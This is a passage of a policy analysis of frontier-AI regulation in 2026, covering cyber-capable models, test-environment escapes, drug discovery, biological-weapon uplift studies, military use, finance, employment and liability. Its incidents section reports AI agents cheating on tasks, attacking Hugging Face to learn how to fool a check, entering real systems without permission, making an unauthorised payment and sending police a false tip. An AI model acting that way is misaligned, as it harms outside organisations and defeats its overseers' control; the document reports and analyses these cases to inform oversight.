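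On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, with computer-checked proofs, based on work by an internal Claude model. The papers concern lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption methods rely on certain problems about these grids being hard to solve. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice-based methods. The fourth gives a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems about lattices with extra structure.

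The new method takes "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger, but faster than polynomial time. For a problem of size 1,000, a polynomial method might need 1,000³ steps, or a billion, while a typical quasi-polynomial method would need about 10³⁰ and an exponential one about 10³⁰¹. These figures only illustrate growth rates and are not estimates of the computation needed to attack a real system. Such an attack would also require a quantum computer far larger than any known to exist.

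The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards for exchanging keys and signing data in a way that resists quantum computers. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to these standards. On 3 December NIST announced that it remained confident in them.

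In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch away from older cryptography now in use because of unpublished discoveries about it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said those discoveries were separate from Anthropic's, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how serious the discoveries are until someone publishes them.

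The lattice work is a good example of expert review, but the experts reviewed the discovery rather than the model that made it, which was still in internal use.

### How AI agents got out of test environments in 2026

AI agents also entered other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. The table lists the best-documented cases, taken from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

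| When (2026) | What happened | Known harm | Developer's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | They took credentials and reached several hundred rows of one company's data | 30 July |
| May to July | OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and entered other services | They obtained limited private data and credentials | 21 July |
| June | An OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission | OpenAI has not named the website | October |
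| 26 June | An OpenAI model used a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | It made an unauthorised payment | October |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | None, since the police website marked the tip as spam | By 10 October |

OpenAI had early warning of the Hugging Face attack. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and some copied private test data into a public dataset.

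Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this a day later.

OpenAI gave the agents 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents found a way to produce the answers dishonestly, then attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a check on how they had got the answers. The attack gained them nothing in the test, because OpenAI's version did not include that check.

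After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which models had entered real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself again that everything was simulated, and malicious software it had put online ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

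Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other incidents there were. By 16 October it had listed 19, most of which it discovered or disclosed months after they happened. It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had told state investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing and withheld details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out. The three figures are for incidents listed, organisations notified and losses of control during testing, so they need not conflict. OpenAI has pointed out that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents (Fortune, 2026).

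Some cases are uncertain in other ways. Australia opened a forensic investigation after an agent reached non-public files on a government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). The research group Transluce found failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the European Commission had asked both companies whether their agents hit organisations in the EU, and was still assessing their answers on 6 December.

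*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is the best outside account of the Hugging Face attack, but it also has limits. Two staff from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

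### Should defenders get a powerful model first?

Anthropic argues that rivals will soon have similar models, so defenders should get early access and use the time before then to repair what they can. Glasswing supports this argument best for companies like Mozilla, which control both their code and its updates. The support is weaker for volunteer maintainers, who may receive reports faster than they can act on them, and for hospitals that install updates months late.

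Limiting Mythos Preview to chosen defenders also left most businesses without access, even after Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. But a model available to every defender is also available to attackers. Public models with weaker attacking skills are a partial answer, and the 2,100 patches that companies made with Opus 4.7 suggest that they can be a good one.

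The case for delaying general release is based on the patching figures. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in late May, attackers could have used it to search for the 455 serious open-source vulnerabilities that maintainers knew about but had not patched, and for many that nobody had reported to them. Anthropic also admitted that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

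But a delay loses its value once attackers can get a comparable model from someone else, and open-weight models are only months behind. Restricted access can also fail. Unauthorised people got into Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A delay of a few months, while defenders use the model, therefore seems better than immediate release or an indefinite hold. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 has since provided for trusted partners to get early access to some models.

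The argument for outside review is strongest for measuring a model's cyber skill, which has to be done before deciding whether to stage its release. AISI showed that a government team can make these measurements. The rise within a month also means that reviewers need to test the version the developer will release. The evidence for giving officials a veto is weaker, since Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos Preview, though a competitor under more commercial pressure might not have done so.

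The incidents call for rules other than a review just before release, which would have come too late to prevent them. They happened during developers' own training, testing and research, mostly with safeguards off or reduced. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. OpenAI found that putting a model in its normal ChatGPT setup could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Extra testing could add to the danger, because reviewers often need a model without its safeguards and have to contain it as securely as the developer does.

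Monitoring during tests might have helped more than a release review. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in.

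## Do drug discovery, defence, finance and employment need rules for the model itself?

In cybersecurity, a model can do damage by itself, so testing the model makes sense. In most other fields, someone has to act on the model's answer before anyone gets hurt, such as a doctor who prescribes a drug or a bank that makes a loan. Governments often supervise these people and institutions already. Whether a rule for the model would help depends on what frontier models do in the field now, who already checks the result, and what those checks miss.

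### Drug discovery

Most drugs work by changing the activity of a particular protein, called the target. Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, is unusual because AI helped to find both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing it, credits its own software, Pharma.AI, which consists largely of specialised models for biology and chemistry. A rule covering only general-purpose frontier models could have missed these specialised models. Drug researchers mostly use frontier models for supporting work, such as reading papers, writing analysis code and planning experiments.

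Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, says the company has taken 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a molecule worth developing. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he added, as quoted in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

An early clinical trial of the AI-derived drug rentosertib gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks and measured how much air they could force out in one breath. The average rose by 98.4 ml among patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives wide 95% confidence intervals, from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. The difference between the groups is 119 ml, with a margin of error of roughly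 130 ml, so chance could still explain it. Patients who stopped treatment because of side effects most often did so because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea.

A Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval, should settle the matter. It will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. Insilico dosed the first patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*.

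This design does not depend on how Insilico found the drug. The FDA's draft guidance on AI, from January 2025, covers AI that produces evidence for regulators, such as a model that predicts which trial patients need close monitoring, and excludes drug discovery. If a model proposes a useless or poisonous molecule, the trials should expose it, as they do most molecules proposed by people, so a rule on the model would add very little to patients' safety.

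### Help with biological weapons

Clinical trials don't stop someone from using a model to make a toxin or a virus, since that person won't apply for approval. Frontier models already outscore experts on some written biology tests. But laboratory work also takes manual skill, which people usually learn from other people.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can replace that teaching. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the usual safety filters off. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

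Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The people with models tended to get further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on a design task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Its main result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, and their best estimate was that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

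The help from models is much clearer when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

It seems that models in 2025 could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. This is reassuring about complete beginners, but less so about trained biologists who lack one piece of knowledge, a group neither study tested. Newer models may also be better at teaching.

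A rule on the model would help here because no other regulator looks at the advice a model gives. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also help if every supplier did it. The rule would need exceptions for legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the episode in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

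Timing is a harder problem. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so reviewers cannot run such a trial for every release. A workable rule would rely on quick written tests before release, with an occasional laboratory trial to check that those tests still predict laboratory performance.

### Military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform, which is open to about 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*).

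Much of this is office work, but some of it is closer to combat. An appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes Claude's use "in connection with various military operations". Fox News reported that the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and says humans make the final decisions.

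Weapons face stricter checks than office software. Under US law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until troops have tried it in realistic conditions and the Pentagon's independent test office has reported on the results. (Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut that office's staff by about half in May 2025.) Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. A directive updated in 2023 also requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use.

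These rules apply to the weapon, and a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports is not one, even if an officer chooses a target partly because of its summary. The checks on such a product are mainly about security. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude passed the government's certification for handling sensitive data in the cloud. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. These tests help keep secrets from leaking, but they do not measure how often a model misreads a report.

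*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from November 2026, would close this gap by treating military AI like other weapons. Models for high-risk missions would need a written risk assessment and independent tests before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm. The 2023 directive already covers AI inside an autonomous weapon, so the proposal overstates when it claims that AI has no equivalent of weapons rules, but the claim is correct for general-purpose models that only advise.

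### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over who decides what a military model may do. The previous autumn, the Pentagon had wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

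At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but refused to let a supplier hold a veto. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant to keep out suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. Alternatively, the government might declare Anthropic essential to national security, which seems inconsistent with calling it a supply-chain risk, and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

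Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts have disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

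The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The California ruling was still in effect at that point.

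On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) supports Anthropic's reading of the law in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, and objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

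Better testing could have settled part of this dispute. The appeals court worried about Claude's built-in restrictions, but the California court found that Anthropic's two bans existed only in the contract and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. An independent team could measure how often Claude refuses a legitimate military request or gets one wrong. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The same concern applies to every frontier model the Pentagon buys.

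The best place for such a test is in the rules for buying and using military AI. A review before public release would examine a different product, because military versions often have different safeguards. The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI for a system that refuses less (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). No test can decide whether a government should be allowed to carry out mass surveillance of its citizens. A model that summarises phone records works the same way with or without a warrant, so legislators have to set the limits on surveillance.

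### Finance

Banks use frontier models to summarise documents, write code, help customer service staff and draft reports. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 75% of UK financial firms used some form of AI, but only 2% of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions.

A bank remains responsible for a bad decision whatever software it used. Supervisors inspect its books and risk controls, and the largest US banks have examiners assigned to them permanently. American guidance from 2011 set a pattern for checking the mathematical models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses: people who did not build the model, and who have the standing to object, should test it before use and keep testing it afterwards. Testing a frontier model is harder because the bank cannot inspect the training data and the developer may change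 the model. The bank can still try it on a few thousand old loan applications.

Supervisors who check banks one by one can miss a danger that the banks share. Suppose ten banks use AI to judge a certain kind of loan, and each has a 2% chance of using a model that badly underestimates the risk. If the models' faults are independent, the chance that three or more banks make the mistake together is about 1 in 1,200. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1 in 50, and all ten would then be wrong. Each bank's chance of error is 2% in both cases, so its own checks would look equally good.

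The market is becoming more concentrated. In the same British survey, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge risks at the same time. It also said trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on who depended on which supplier. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests built around AI.

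The European Union already lets financial supervisors oversee important technology suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

A rule on the model could save work by having one competent team test it for common faults, so that hundreds of banks don't each do the same job badly. It could also require developers to warn banks before changing a model. But no test before release can reveal how many banks will depend on a model, since none of them has bought it yet. Supervisors need a register of suppliers for that, and banks need a fallback. They would need one even more if a government gained the power to withdraw models, because an order to shut down a model that half the banks use could itself cause a crisis. (Models that help criminals attack banks are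 part of the cybersecurity problem.)

### A warning system borrowed from bank rules

Finance also offers a method for spotting shared dangers. "Macro-prudential" rules protect the financial system as a whole, whereas ordinary supervision protects individual banks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a version for AI developers. It covers models that developers use internally, so it would not show how much banks depend on AI.

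The upper layer is a reporting system. Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, thefts and loss of control to a public coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of specialists, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, with a response already planned. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as one jailbreak that works on two developers' models. That would matter to a bank whose backup model comes from a different developer, because both its models might fail in the same way.

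The lower layer sets safeguards in proportion to risk. It borrows from Basel III, the international bank standards written after the 2008 crisis, which require banks to fund riskier lending with more of their shareholders' money. Mehta measures the potential reach of a failure by "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A and R both range from 0 to 1. A is how independently the model can act compared with the most autonomous system so far, and R is how much it can affect compared with the most widely deployed one. A model with C = 100 and A = 0.9 scores 1.8 inside a sealed test environment, where R = 0.02. The same model scores 54 when connected to most of the company's systems, where R = 0.6, so by this measure its developer would need to be thirty times as cautious.

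Another score counts hours of adversarial testing, with each hour multiplied by ratings for the tester's independence and access. On Mehta's illustrative scale, the access multiplier is 0.2 for a tester who can only send requests to the model and 1 for one who can examine its weights. A thousand hours by fully independent outsiders with the poorest access therefore count as 200, while a thousand hours by insiders with full access and an independence multiplier of, say, 0.3 count as 300. A third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A worrying combination of scores would trigger tighter network isolation, slower deployment or an outside audit. Requirements would also rise across the industry when abilities were improving quickly.

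The attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness in this calculation. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be confined to a test environment, so an honest assessor might have scored them as having almost no reach a week before the attack. Mehta anticipates this by setting a minimum R for very capable models, but describes that minimum as small. If containment is what is most likely to fail, the score should depend much less on it.

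Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking is imperfect. Nobody can audit "capability" the way auditors reconcile a bank's accounts, AI changes within weeks or months, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. The numbers might therefore give false assurance, and the proposal includes no experiments to show that they work. The reporting layer looks more useful for now, because it needs only prompt reports and somebody with the authority to act on them. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which Mehta suggests for the job, can currently demand such reports.

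### Employment

Models now do parts of many jobs, including coding, translation, customer support and routine legal research. Employers generally don't need approval to use them this way. Labour law mostly governs how people lose their jobs. In the United States, for example, most employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used ADP payroll data on millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes at each employer. Employment of software developers that age was nearly 20% below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held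 steady or grew.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The average effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 1%. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution also found no clear disruption to the US labour market by autumn 2025. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier technological shifts, but the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

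These results conflict less than they seem. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall among them reduces its total employment by only about 1%, which is easy to miss in an average. The Danish survey covered people who had jobs, so it can show little about graduates whom nobody hired. Another 2025 study, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, of records from 285,000 American firms found that those adopting AI employed fewer junior staff, mainly because they hired fewer.

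The cause is still in dispute. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic could explain much of the fall in employment among young programmers. The Stanford team still found the pattern after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, so AI probably explains some of it. All of these data predate the agents of 2026.

A test before release could not have predicted any of these numbers. It can show that a model does a bookkeeping task well, but the effect on bookkeepers depends on how many firms buy the model, what they charge and how much more bookkeeping customers then buy. Suppose the labour needed for each job and the price both fall by 20%. Total hours of work would then fall by about 11% if demand responds weakly to price (an elasticity of 0.5), but rise by about 12% if it responds strongly (an elasticity of 1.5).

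Blocking one model would also do little for workers if employers could buy a similar one. Governments can respond better after release, with unemployment insurance, wage top-ups for people who move to worse-paid jobs, and subsidies for employers who take on trainees. They need up-to-date payroll data to deliver this support in time. They could also require developers to publish which kinds of work people use their models for, as Anthropic already does in its Economic Index.

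A tool that ranks job applicants is different, because somebody can test it for bias before an employer uses it. New York City has required annual bias audits of such tools since 2023. But these audits cover the hiring tool rather than the underlying model, which may be harmless when used in an accounts department.

### The four fields compared

| Field | What do frontier models do now? | Who already checks the result? | What would a rule on the model add? |
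|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Read papers, write code and plan experiments | Drug regulators, through clinical trials | Little for patients, but a check on help with biological weapons |
| Defence | Office work, intelligence analysis and support for operations | Weapons testers, and security staff for ordinary software | Reliability tests for each serious military use, best placed in purchasing rules |
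| Finance | Summarise, code, draft and help with customers | Bank supervisors, mostly one bank at a time | Shared testing and notice of changes, but no measure of dependence |
| Employment | Parts of many office jobs | Nobody before adoption; labour law covers layoffs | Almost nothing before release; usage data afterwards |

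## Why might developers' own safety rules not be enough?

Developers already test their models, write their own safety rules and sometimes hold a model back. If all of them did this well, the gaps in outside supervision would matter much less. But economists have a standard argument for expecting companies to take too much risk, even when the people running them are competent and mean well.

### Why a careful company might release too early

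Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on outsiders, which economists call an externality. If criminals use a model to lock a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients are harmed, though they may never have bought anything from the developer.

The developer knows more about its model than anyone else. Its staff have used it for months, and they know which tests went badly and which ones they skipped. Customers see mostly what the company publishes. They might pay more for a safer model, but they can't tell which models are safer, so a developer earns little from precautions they can't see.

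A company that delays a release to do more testing loses business if its rivals don't wait. Two developers might each prefer three more months of testing if the other did the same, yet both release immediately. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed for this in its own rules, saying it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would not do so lightly (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). The New York Times later reported, from internal emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

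Finally, a company cannot pay for damage beyond its assets. Past that point it goes bankrupt, and the victims or taxpayers bear the rest.

Suppose, for example, that a company can earn $500 million by releasing a model early, but the release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is the harm multiplied by its probability, or $1 billion, which is twice the profit. But the company can pay at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It expects to come out $450 million ahead, so it releases the model.

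Now suppose that three more months of testing would cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000 but cost the company $200 million in lost sales. Waiting would reduce society's expected loss by $900 million but the company's by only $45 million, so the company doesn't wait.

The answer depends on the figures, and a company that could pay more than $500 billion would hold the model back. The example also leaves out what customers gain from the model beyond what they pay for it. If that came to another $600 million, early release would be better for society than no release, though waiting might be better still. On the other hand, the example assumes that courts always make the company pay. If victims could prove the cause only half the time, the company's expected loss would fall to $25 million.

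### What liability and insurance could repair

Liability law makes a company pay for harm to outsiders and leaves release decisions with the people who know the model best, so no official has to decide in advance which models are safe. It works well when victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay for it.

Much of the law on frontier models is still unclear. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, brought under a state law against computer misuse. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale.

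However clear the law is, a company cannot pay $1 trillion in damages if it does not have the money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened. In the invented example, the company would leave $950 billion of the worst harm unpaid, or $950 million after accounting for its probability. If a smaller accident with the same cause had a 1-in-10 chance of happening, punitive damages of $9.5 billion would make up that expected shortfall, and the company could afford them. But a court would have to estimate the size and probability of something that never happened, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times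 the compensation.

Compulsory insurance is another possibility. If the company had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion, and the company would not release the model. But no private insurer could provide that much cover. With $200 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $200 million, and early release would still be profitable.

Insurance could also help, because insurers have their own money at stake, which gives them a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil prefers insurance to letting developers choose their own safety auditors, who have a conflict of interest.

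Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, but there have been no AI catastrophes. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government set up a programme under which certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call", in which its staff describe an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017.

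In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In an earlier modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI catastrophes. They acknowledge that losses would be much harder to estimate than for a bomb in one city, because an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger others. But they argue that an AI-assisted cyberattack would damage things that insurers already know how to value, and that people thought terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears.

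That last claim seems too strong, because a data call collects estimates of what a scenario would cost, not how likely it is. In the invented example, it would supply the $1 trillion cost but not the 1 in 1,000 probability, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. Evidence about likelihood would have to come from evaluations and incident reports. Still, a data call is inexpensive, and a court considering the punitive damages Weil proposes could use its estimates. It also avoids a danger of copying the whole terrorism programme, which is that a government promise to cover the worst losses would again leave developers with little reason to prevent them.

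### What a developer has to lose

The economic argument treats the company's assets as the most it can lose, which understates how much the owners of a successful developer could lose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic had laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Most of that value is expected future business, which a catastrophe could destroy whatever the courts decided. For the owners of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that wipes it out is an expected loss of $1.4 billion, nearly three times the $500 million profit from early release.

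This is a serious reply, but it applies only if people would trace the disaster to the company. It also applies much less to a small developer, or to one that will run out of money unless it releases something soon.

Developers also have the advantage of knowing their models. They can change a test in a day when a new risk appears, whereas a regulator might take a year to change a rule. They also sometimes give up revenue for safety, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to chosen defenders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

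### Published frameworks and whether companies follow them

The main developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", roughly meaning that it makes existing routes to severe harm easier, OpenAI promises safeguards before release. If it reaches "Critical", meaning that it could create new routes to severe harm, the safeguards must also cover development.

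A company that writes its own safety framework can usually change it, and the company also decides whether a model has reached a threshold. A framework may also not cover every model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets certain legal duties, covers the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. Most of the escapes of 2026 involved models in training or testing.

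Outsiders have tried to measure whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments they had made in 2023. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 scored zero. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, published grades from a panel of independent experts. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable AI.

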